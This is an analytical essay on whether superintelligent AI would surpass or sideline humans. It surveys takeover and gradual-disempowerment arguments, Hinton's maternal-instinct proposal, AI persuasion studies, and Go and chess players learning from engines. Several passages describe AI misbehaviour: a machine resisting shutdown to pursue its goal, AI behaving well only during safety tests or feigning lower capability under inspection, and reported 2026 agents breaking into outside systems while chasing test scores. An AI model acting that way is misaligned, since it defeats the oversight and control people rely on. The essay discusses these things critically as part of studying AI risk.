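Bostrom suggests that humans are probably the stupidest species capable of starting a technological civilisation. Evolution increased our ancestors' intelligence gradually, and they built a civilisation once they were intelligent enough. The few thousand years since then have been too short for evolution to change the brain much. We should therefore expect to be just above the minimum intelligence that civilisation requires, and we have no reason to think that this is near the maximum possible.

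The weak point is the claim that civilisation began as soon as people were clever enough. Our species is about 300,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. It then appeared independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years. A warmer and steadier climate seems a likelier explanation than several populations crossing an intellectual threshold at about the same time. People may have been clever enough for a very long time, which would mean we are further above the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation, but not that we are near the maximum possible.

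In *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?*, the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig (2011) argue that if more intelligence were useful, evolution should have provided it, unless it had drawbacks. They describe several. Bigger heads make birth more dangerous. Stimulants such as Ritalin tend to help people who concentrate badly but can make others perform worse, which suggests that more attention helps only up to a point. A stronger memory would preserve things that people need to forget, as happens in post-traumatic stress disorder.

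Energy seems to have been another constraint on the brain's evolution. According to *Efficient coding predicts synaptic conductance*, a modelling study of the connections between neurons, cells in the central nervous system usually transmit as much information as possible per unit of energy, not per second. A brain that evolved to save energy could be much slower than the fastest possible brain.

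I think Hills and Hertwig's argument identifies limits on brains but has little bearing on machines, which don't have to fit through a birth canal and can get their power from the grid. Even so, people often take it as a reason to doubt that intelligence can go much higher.

If evolution has already found nearly the best compromise for a brain, then *H* is close to current human intelligence, and the pessimists' case is stronger. On Bostrom's account, humans have more room to improve, though machines would have the same room and fewer obstacles.

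### Is intelligence a ladder?

All of this assumes that one mind can be further along than another. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues that this is a mistake, because intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, which different minds combine differently. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but nobody concludes that squirrels are smarter than people. Engineers can't optimise everything at once, so Kelly expects many specialised artificial minds, each better than us at some things but none better at everything. He also asks what evidence there is that human intelligence isn't already at the maximum.

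Yudkowsky and Soares respond to this kind of objection in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, another of their online supplements. They agree that intelligence isn't a single quantity, but note that the same is true of animal intelligence, and humans still far outclass chimpanzees. A similar gap could open between machines and us.

Their reply works against the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. If we list a hundred abilities and a machine is better at all of them, it is ahead of us, and we never had to add the abilities together. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence needs only this sort of comparison. The reply doesn't show that anyone can build such a machine, and here Kelly's point about trade-offs matters more. The evidence since 2017 is mixed. In the 2024 round of WMT, an annual machine-translation competition, the general-purpose model Claude 3.5 Sonnet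 beat specialised translation systems in most of the language pairs. At chess, specialised programs still crush general-purpose models. But a general-purpose model can run a chess program when it needs one, so it doesn't have to be good at chess itself. (People can do that too, at 10 bits per second.)

Chess and Go programs already beat the best human players, so humans weren't at the maximum in those games. Kelly has a stronger argument when he says that thinking alone doesn't solve scientific problems. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider. The need for experiments would slow machines down, but it slows people down too, so it wouldn't close the gap between them.

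### What an IQ of 1000 would mean

El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) write in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* that people could still compete with an AI whose IQ was 200, but would become "invisible" to one with an IQ of 1000. They equate an IQ of 1000 with a million times human problem-solving capacity, but don't explain the conversion.

An IQ score is a way of ranking people. Test makers give the test to a large sample, put the results in order, and fit them to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A score of 130 is two standard deviations above average, which means that the person did better than about 98 percent of people. The best of all eight billion people alive would score about 195. A score of 1000 would be

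(1000 − 100) / 15 = 60

standard deviations above average. On a bell curve, about one person in 10⁷⁸⁴ would score that high, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. There is nobody to rank the machine against, so the number has no meaning. Nor could it mean that the machine was ten times as intelligent as an average person, because the scale has no true zero. Someone with an IQ of 140 isn't twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70.

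*Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) uses a similar scale, on which rats score 10, chimpanzees 30 and Einstein 200, but it warns in capital letters that IQ doesn't work this way.

Giving the machine an IQ test wouldn't help much. The test is useful for people because those who do well on its puzzles tend to do well at other mental work, but a machine might be brilliant at the puzzles and hopeless at everything else. Bostrom imagines learning that a future AI has an IQ of 6,455. We would have no idea what it could do, or even whether it had the general intelligence of an ordinary adult.

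## The view that machines would come to dominate, and its critics

Even if we knew what a machine with an IQ of 6,455 could do, we wouldn't know what it would choose to do. It might be able to find every unused ability in the human brain but have no reason to look. People, for example, know a lot about what chickens need and use most of that knowledge to produce cheap meat and eggs. At Starmus, a science festival in Tenerife, Geoffrey Hinton said in October 2026 that people think they are smarter than chickens and therefore don't consider them worthy of rights, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color.

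This view rests on what philosophers call the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a machine of almost any intelligence could have almost any ultimate goal. Some people doubt it. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), which catalogues arguments against worrying about AI, includes the argument that a superintelligence would be kind, because humans became less violent and more inclusive as they advanced intellectually. But those humans already had sympathy and shame for their culture to build on, whereas a machine might understand shame perfectly without ever feeling it.

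People who expect machines to dominate disagree about how it would happen. A machine might seize control, institutions might gradually stop needing people, or people might willingly hand control to machines.

### Takeover by a misaligned machine

Yudkowsky and Soares begin their argument with how companies make AI. Engineers train a modern system by adjusting billions of numbers until it does well on the training tasks, rather than by writing goals into it. Systems with quite different goals could do equally well on those tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody is close to solving the problem of alignment, which is getting an AI to pursue what its makers or users intend. They expect a superintelligence built with current methods to care about many strange things, none of which its makers chose.

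In *Instrumental Convergence*, another online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a machine could be dangerous even if its goal sounds harmless, such as calculating digits of pi. They compare such machines to drivers, who have many different destinations but nearly all need to stop for fuel. The pi machine could calculate more digits with more computers and electricity, so it has a reason to acquire both. It can't calculate anything if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even without an instinct for survival. It also has a reason to stop people from building a second superintelligence, which might want the same resources for something else. People remain a danger to the machine, however weak they are, as long as they can build a rival, and it can't be sure how soon they will.

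A machine that wanted a thousand digits of pi and nothing more would need very little. The argument therefore relies on goals that no amount of resources can fully satisfy, but one of these might be enough. Suppose that a machine has 1,000 goals, and each has a 1 percent chance of being insatiable, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is insatiable is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%

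Some people draw hope from the same arithmetic. If a machine cares about a thousand strange things, one of them might be human welfare, and a machine that owned the solar system would need very little of it to keep eight billion people comfortable. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that happy, free, living humans wouldn't be the best way to fulfil any of its goals. A machine that enjoyed conversation, for example, could build better conversationalists. They also don't expect several superintelligences to protect people by keeping each other in check, because the machines could agree to divide the resources among themselves and wouldn't want to share with anyone else.

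A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the book's central thesis unproven. The thesis depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned machine could actually overthrow humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. By then, people may have had years of practice with weaker systems that misbehaved in similar ways. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the book that this practice may not help, because engineers can test their methods only on machines too weak to take over, but the methods must work on a machine powerful enough to do so.

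### Losing control a little at a time

People could also lose control without any machine seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today largely because they depend on people. People influence them visibly by voting and shopping. They also have influence because nothing works without their labour and thought, but this is easier to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that could do without human work.

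About 60 percent of American GDP goes to labour, a share that has stayed stable for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP. Companies grow, ship and brew coffee because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because somebody needs their work. If machines did that work instead, companies would have less reason to produce what people want.

States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has given them a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. In South Korea and Taiwan, autocratic governments invested in education, and Kulveit and colleagues think this helped turn both countries into democracies two generations later. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have little need to please its citizens. Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that destroyed its followers used to die out with them, but it could survive if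 machines did most of the writing, spreading and reading.

These losses would reinforce each other. A company that profits from replacing people can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, which makes it easier to replace more of them. Its competitors would have to follow or go out of business.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a mechanism that could leave human potential unused. If companies and students expect machines to take over a skill, they have less reason to invest in it, even while people are still better at it. Employers might therefore stop paying for people to learn just as a superintelligence became able to teach better than any teacher before it.

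In the milder version of this future, people stay rich and have a flourishing culture but lose their influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare them to many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have new tools for making and sharing art and stronger links between tribes, but little political influence in the countries they live in. In the harsher version, machines outbid people for land and energy, and people end up like cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed in ways they neither understand nor influence.

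Norway is a partial counterexample. It had been a democracy for decades before it found oil, and it has remained one even though its government has earned enormous sums from an industry that needs relatively few workers. This suggests that institutions built while a state needs its citizens may survive when it needs them less. But Norway still needs people for nearly everything else, unlike the state Kulveit and colleagues describe, which doesn't need them at all.

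*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual accounts, observes that they all assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. People might well interrupt it, since they would have years to notice what was happening and would at first still run the power stations. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the same process could weaken people's ability to act together, because machines would increasingly shape what they read and whom they talk to.

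### Machines as heirs

Some people expect machines to replace humanity and see no reason to object. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines "the children of our minds". In Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, a critic of such views quotes his claim that human genes, after four billion years of competition, had finally outsmarted themselves.

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards), argued in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI or "augmented humans" will inevitably succeed us. He reasoned that no government or organisation can make decisions for all of humanity, that researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

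Patel accepted all of this, but the case for it is weaker than he acknowledged. Without a world government, countries phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, so people can sometimes stop doing something profitable. Many sceptics also deny that intelligence reliably brings power. And if the successors are augmented humans, they are an example of what Chalmers calls integration, in which human minds keep up with machines.

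Sutton also thinks people should be proud of what they are making. He divides the history of the universe into four stages: dust became stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now making designed beings. Parents can make intelligent children without understanding intelligence, but designers could understand and improve what they make. He says we can choose whether to regard such machines as our offspring or as strangers.

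Patel replied that kinship isn't enough, because the Nazis were human too, and nobody would happily hand power to a generation of them. He wanted machines to have good values, much as parents want their children to have integrity without planning their careers. Sutton asked whether there are any values everyone can agree on. Patel didn't think so, but said parents can teach their children to be honest anyway. Sutton then suggested any change should be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with the start of his argument, because if nobody can decide for humanity, nobody can consent on its behalf.

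Sutton put it more bluntly in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), saying that the light of humanity, including its consciousness, "can go on without meat humans". The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told the same magazine that people with such aims were playing dice with humanity's future and that the law should treat this as a crime. Sutton's claim also requires the machines to be conscious, since successors that were very capable but experienced nothing would not continue humanity's consciousness. Anil Seth, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi argued in a Nature commentary in October 2026 that existing AI systems are not conscious and that intelligence alone is insufficient evidence of experience, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026).

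These views have a small organised following. In May 2026, Vox's *The people who want AI to replace humanity* described an invitation-only symposium in New York about building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to take over. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats such a takeover as one way humanity could lose control, by giving up the ability to set its own goals.

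In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) makes a less drastic proposal, that people hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs, but only after making sure that the AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested. People would survive, but nobody would need them to make decisions. The AIs' values would also change as they reflected, which would let them correct our moral mistakes but might also change how much they value people.

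### Hinton's mothers and babies

At the 2025 Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, Hinton said that attempts to keep AI submissive would fail because the machines would be much smarter than us and would find ways around any restriction. The only case he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother. He therefore wants developers to give AI something like maternal instincts, so that it cares more about people than about itself.

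He repeated the proposal in Toronto in 2026. According to BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, he showed a slide saying that such machines would want people "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential". On this view, people have unused potential that machines would help them reach, but it would be small compared with the machines' own. Chalmers's scheme would class this outcome as inferiority, even though the machines would be kind.

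Hinton expanded on this at Starmus that October. A baby's crying can determine what its far more capable mother does, because her instincts push her to respond. An AI that could rewrite its own code might delete such an instinct, so he thinks developers should design it not to want to. A mother may long to sleep while her baby cries, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. Yudkowsky and Soares reason similarly that a machine judges any change to its goals by the goals it already has, so it would tend to keep those goals whether they were kind or indifferent. Developers might therefore get only one chance to put the instinct in.

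Hinton told the festival that he didn't think there was much time left to intervene while people still understood the machines. He also worried that an AI might recognise a safety test and behave well only until it was over, which he called the Volkswagen effect after the cars that cheated in emissions tests. In an interview with The Telegraph, which IBTimes UK summarises, he said humanity would be "toast" unless machines cared about people. He had earlier put the risk that AI would drive humanity extinct within 30 years at 10 to 20 percent. Asked about this in Toronto, he said he "optimistically" believed it was below 15 percent.

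Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who also spoke at Ai4, called Hinton's proposal the wrong way to frame the problem. My Big Plunge's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns* reports that she wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Hinton's comparison of AI to a mother and humans to her baby supports Li's objection. A crying baby can get its mother out of bed, but it doesn't choose where the family lives, and if it reaches for a knife, she takes the knife away. Babies also grow up, and most mothers want them to, but Hinton's slide implies that humans never would.

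Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, favored partnership between people and AI over forcing values into machines. Partnership would give people more say than babies have, but a superintelligence would need a reason to remain a partner, and people might have little to offer it.

No one knows how to build a maternal instinct into a machine. In human mothers it comes from hormones, a long evolutionary history and the child's own genes, none of which a language model has. IBTimes UK notes that researchers have no reliable way to ensure that a superintelligence would put human safety first. Hinton described his idea as "the best I can do here, so far" and has also called for a ban on developing superintelligence.

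### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reject the idea that AI is like a separate species. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so calling AI normal doesn't mean they expect its effects to be small. They call their thesis a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat AI.

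Narayanan and Kapoor replace intelligence with two other concepts, capability and power. By power they mean the ability to change one's environment. They argue that humans are powerful because they use tools, and that AI is one more tool, so the fair comparison is between an AI and people using AI. They see no useful sense in which the AI alone would be more intelligent than those people. They expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and human work to consist increasingly of directing and controlling AI (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

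Powerful inventions also spread slowly. Factories took decades to benefit much from electricity, because owners had to rearrange buildings and retrain workers. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, gives a more recent example. In 2025, after OpenAI's most capable kind of model had been available in ChatGPT for some time, fewer than 1 percent of free users and fewer than 7 percent of paying users were using it on a given day. A company can change that overnight by making the better model the default, so the delay is partly due to product settings. Narayanan doesn't expect AI that improves itself to be an exception.

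The takeover argument can move very quickly from a machine's cleverness to its control of the world. A serious challenge to it is that people can test a machine before giving it power. When a new system for prescribing drugs does well in an exam, a hospital still tries it on easy cases, checks the results and keeps a doctor in charge. If everybody did this, an AI would gain power only as fast as people came to trust it.

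Kulveit and colleagues give the best reason to doubt that everybody would keep checking the machine's decisions. If the machine is usually right, a company that insists on checking each decision will lose business to one that doesn't. The essay *AI is not normal technology* objects more generally to treating AI as just a new tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. Unlike an ordinary tool, an AI could pretend to be less capable while someone is inspecting it.

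Other sceptics deny that a machine would want power. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun wrote that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate, which humans have because they evolved as social primates competing for rank. This is a good answer to films about robots that hate us, but it doesn't address the pi machine, which would seek electricity even though it has no interest in rank.

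Whether intelligence brings power is harder to settle. The cleverest people rarely run countries, and a lone human in a forest doesn't dominate the chimpanzees. Humans as a species dominate them through weapons, language and organisations built up over thousands of years. This suggests that power comes more from accumulated knowledge and cooperation than from individual intelligence. But AI systems may start with both, because they learn from most of what people have written down and companies can run thousands of copies that work together.

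### Escapes and pauses in 2026

The takeover argument was almost entirely theoretical until July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly set-up tests. OpenAI paused some of its training more than once and reportedly shelved the release of a model that didn't reliably stay within the limits its users set. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to pace its progress, and Sam Altman agreed. At the White House, six large technology companies then signed a voluntary safety agreement that cannot be enforced in court.

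These incidents show that leading companies can't reliably keep their current systems within the boundaries they set. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. This looks like a small case of the pattern Yudkowsky and Soares describe, in which a harmless goal gives a machine a reason to do harmful things.

The agents were pursuing a score, people discovered the attacks within days, and OpenAI could still stop them, so the attacks aren't evidence that a superintelligence would take over. Narayanan and Kapoor could cite the pauses as proof that institutions react when a technology goes wrong. A much more capable machine might foresee the reaction and avoid causing it, but we can't judge how likely that is from attacks that people discovered.

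### A helper that changes minds

A superintelligence that developed human abilities would have to change how people think, which creates a danger that ordinary tools don't. Someone who buys a bad calculator can check its answers, but if a machine changes a person's beliefs and standards, that person will use the changed standards to judge the change. The person's gratitude would then be weak evidence that the machine had helped, because a skilled manipulator would produce it too.

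Human teachers have the same power on a smaller scale. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares how well AI and skilled people change minds, using four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a human or an AI, without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unpolitical.

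The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, while the AI systems moved them by about 13. None of the human persuaders in the first two experiments reliably beat the AI average. In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21 pence.

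The machines seem to have won because they wrote more. Their average reply was 294 words and appeared in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. The AI's checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds.

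Whether the claims were true mattered much less, since accurate and inaccurate ones were about equally persuasive. How much participants suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to how much it actually did (a correlation of 0.05). They also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. The feeling of having learned something is therefore poor evidence of having learned it, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to be taught by a superintelligence. The Socratic assistant that Lara and Deckers proposed might be safer, but a clever enough questioner can still lead people to any conclusion.

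When researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy discussions, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. Each conversation was a single text exchange with a stranger that lasted about 15 minutes, and no one knows how daily conversations with a trusted adviser would affect people over several years.

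Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted in 2025 that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is a very small sacrifice, so the experiment doesn't refute them, but it makes their prediction look less likely to hold.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to help the humans catch up. They gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, see how much each of their conversations had changed someone's mind, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards these debaters made 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could easily have been chance. This surprised the researchers, because board game players have improved after exposure to programs that beat them.

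## What Go and chess players learned from machines that beat them

The debaters had eight hours with their coaching tool, but chess and Go players have had years with programs that beat them. The players' games are the best evidence we have on whether people can learn from something much better than they are. Deep Blue won at chess in 1997, and AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. Anyone with a decent home computer can now run a program stronger than the best human players. Archives hold professional games from long before programs surpassed people, so researchers can use a modern program to grade the moves people made before and after that point.

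These programs are poor teaching tools in one respect, because they show a recommended move and an estimated chance of winning but leave players to work out the reasons. But the rules never change, and a player can test a new idea the same afternoon, which is rarely possible in medicine or government.

### Better moves after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to surround more territory than the other, and can capture the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to them.

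Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, graded 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they had KataGo, a free program far stronger than any person, choose its own move in the same position. KataGo then estimated the chance of winning after each of the two moves, and the human move received a score:

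quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move)

If KataGo's move would win 55 percent of the time and the human's 52 percent, the human move scores 97. Shin and colleagues looked only at the first 60 moves of each game, because earlier research suggested that people learned from AI mainly in that part of the game.

The quality of Go players' moves hardly changed for 66 years, then rose clearly after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo won its matches and strong programs became available. The calculation allows for differences between players, so the rise isn't just due to stronger players replacing weaker ones.

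Shin and colleagues measured a game's novelty by how early a move produced a sequence that no earlier game in the database contained. After AlphaGo, professionals played these new moves sooner, and the moves were better. New moves had been 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves on average, but the difference shrank to about 0.09 points as new moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60.

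The paper's title credits novelty with the improvement, but its figures support this only weakly. By this definition, only one of the 60 moves in each game is new. Making that move half a point better would raise the average by less than 0.01 points, while the total gain was about 0.6. New moves could still matter more if they led to positions that people then played better.

### Insight or memory

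Shin and colleagues tested whether memorising the programs' moves could explain the players' improvement. The improvement remained when they removed the roughly 40 percent of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, even though 99 percent of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before by move 21, so players could hardly have memorised the best reply. Players also gave better replies just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's choice. The rise in novelty remained when the researchers added 600,000 moves from a program's games to the older records, which suggests that people weren't only copying new sequences from machines.

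These tests show that players did more than memorise whole openings. But Go players also memorise sequences for a single corner, and a familiar corner can appear on a board that is otherwise new. A player who had learned the best corner sequences from a program would play better moves in new positions, perhaps without knowing why they were better. A good opening might also make the rest of the game easier. And because professionals all gained access to the programs at about the same time, there is no comparison group without access. We can't tell from this design how much of the gain came from insight.

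*Matilda* (2026) approaches the problem by predicting which moves people will choose. Giving the model the results of a KataGo search improved its predictions of professionals' moves by about as much for games from 2014–15 as for games from 2025, but made almost no difference for amateurs. The paper treats the similarity between the two periods as a sign that today's professionals haven't simply memorised machine moves. I doubt it shows that much, because the model starts from a network that already imitates players of each period. It may therefore predict the popular memorised moves before any search begins.

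Sukwoong Choi and colleagues, in *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, examined 749,190 professional moves from before and after the public release of an AI Go program. They also found that players improved, mostly because they made fewer mistakes and their worst mistakes were less serious. The gains were largest early in the game and among younger players. Openings are the easiest part to memorise, but a program's judgment should also be especially useful there, because nobody can calculate far enough ahead to be sure which move is best. The age difference is harder to explain by memorisation alone, unless younger players spent more time with the programs.

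### A new style, and a gap that remains

Two studies follow Go players past 2021, but they measure how people play rather than how well. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) studied strategic tension, the degree to which unsettled parts of the board depend on each other, in professional games from 1980 to 2026. They had KataGo predict who would end up owning each point, then added a stone at a random empty point and noted which groups and disputed areas changed together. They repeated this many times to build a network, and used the largest eigenvalue of its matrix to measure the tension. When tension is high, a player can't settle one part of the board without affecting several others.

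Tension stayed fairly level until 2007, began to rise around 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its old level. It is still slightly lower than in games between strong programs. The early rise fits the paper's title poorly, because programs in 2008 needed a head start of several stones to beat a professional, and it seems unlikely that professionals were learning their style from them. The jump after 2016 fits much better.

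Among amateurs, tension falls as players improve, because beginners fight one small battle after another, so higher tension doesn't necessarily mean better play. Cerioli and colleagues think that modern professionals no longer simplify their games too early and have learned to handle more unresolved fights at once. The professionals' error rate still rises as the fights accumulate, while the programs' error rate stays low.

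Openings seem to have followed a similar course. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Cerioli et al.), which covers games from 1600 to 2024, found that professionals changed their openings fastest soon after AlphaGo and then settled down. So the change in style has probably levelled off. Move quality may have kept rising after 2021, but neither study measured it.

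The gain up to 2021 was small compared with the gap between human and machine play. An earlier paper, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), estimated that a human move lowers the probability of winning by about 3.5 percentage points compared with the program's choice. If that was the starting gap, an improvement of 0.6 points closes about a sixth of it. This comparison is rough because the two papers don't cover exactly the same moves.

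If a player has a 50 percent chance of beating a program at the start of a game and loses 3.5 percentage points on every move, the chance falls to zero after about 14 moves (50 / 3.5). If the player improves and loses only 2.9 points per move, that takes about 17 moves. In a real game the losses shrink as the chance nears zero, but the improved player still loses.

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, said in Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* that the results suggest people will "massively increase their potential". A gain of a sixth of the gap isn't massive, but it is impressive compared with 66 years of almost no progress.

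In chess, the best people have ratings of about 2,850, while the best programs reach roughly 3,650 on their own lists. The usual formula for the score that the weaker side can expect gives

1 / (1 + 10^(800/400)) = 1/101 ≈ 1 percent,

or about one draw in 50 games. Programs earn their ratings mostly against each other, so the two scales may not match exactly. Human ratings also can't show how much people have learned from programs, because if every player improves equally, nobody's rating changes.

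### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so it may have found ideas that people never had. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract some of these ideas and teach them to four grandmasters. Their study is closer than the Go studies to what people hope for from a superintelligent teacher, although the researchers had to do most of the teaching themselves.

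AlphaZero combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a search that tries out sequences of moves. Each layer of the network turns a position into a long list of numbers. One of the layers that Schut and colleagues studied produces 16,384 numbers, which together define a point in a space with that many dimensions. A concept is a direction in this space, and the further a position lies in that direction, the more of the concept it contains.

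To find a direction, they compared the sequence of moves that the search preferred with weaker sequences it had rejected. They looked for a vector *v* that gave the preferred positions at least as high a score as the rejected ones at every step:

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every step *t*

Here *z*ₜ⁺ and *z*ₜ⁻ are the network's numbers for the preferred and rejected positions, and ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in *v*. Keeping this sum small makes most entries zero, which removes anything irrelevant to the concept. If a plan worked by avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality. They searched only positions where a slightly weaker version of AlphaZero preferred a different move, because they wanted concepts AlphaZero had learned late in training.

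Most of the vectors the researchers found were useless or already familiar. To filter them, the researchers first tested whether another network could learn the concept each one represented. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished version on fewer than 20 percent of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others, then compared its results with those from training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the concepts.

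They then tested each remaining concept for novelty by trying to rebuild it from patterns in 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games, and again from patterns in the same number of positions from human games. A concept passed only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original ones (0.024 × 0.729 ≈ 0.017). This is a rather weak sense of "new", because people might have thought of an idea and never played it.

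The four grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, whom Schut and colleagues thank by name in their 2023 preprint. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and calculations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

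| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 afterwards. In one of the first puzzles, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it further along the same diagonal, provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the position of Black's king, which let White sacrifice the queen a few moves later. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of the four new ones afterwards.

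Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12. But if each concept is one observation, those counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would still be statistically significant, but by a smaller margin, and it comes from only four people.

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and note that the first puzzles may have taught the grandmasters to expect strange moves in general. They had no control group that studied unrelated AlphaZero moves between the two rounds, which could have tested this. They also didn't test later whether the lessons lasted or helped in real games.

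*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, raises another doubt. Strong players often know an idea and see it on the board, but reject it because they miss a critical move several steps later. If that happened here, the grandmasters lacked AlphaZero's ability to calculate, which no lesson could give them. The scores may also understate what the grandmasters learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their final-round comments but chose another.

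I think the study shows that people can probably learn some of what a superhuman program knows, at least if they are already among the best in the world. It can't show how much they could learn, because the researchers kept only concepts that another network could learn quickly and removed many of the rest without checking whether a person could have understood them.

### The amateur who beat KataGo

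People can also learn from one machine how to beat another. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to find KataGo's weaknesses by playing repeatedly against a fixed copy of it. The attacking program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it didn't play Go well. Its most successful trick was to let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surround the ring. KataGo evaluated the ring as safe until it was too late to save the stones.

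Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of Wang's co-authors, studied the trick and learned to use it without a computer's help. The Financial Times reported in February 2023 that he had won 14 of 15 games against KataGo. He had to adapt the trick to different replies in each game, so memorising one sequence wouldn't have been enough. His wins are better evidence of understanding than the Go studies provide, although the trick is much simpler than most of the ideas behind KataGo's play.

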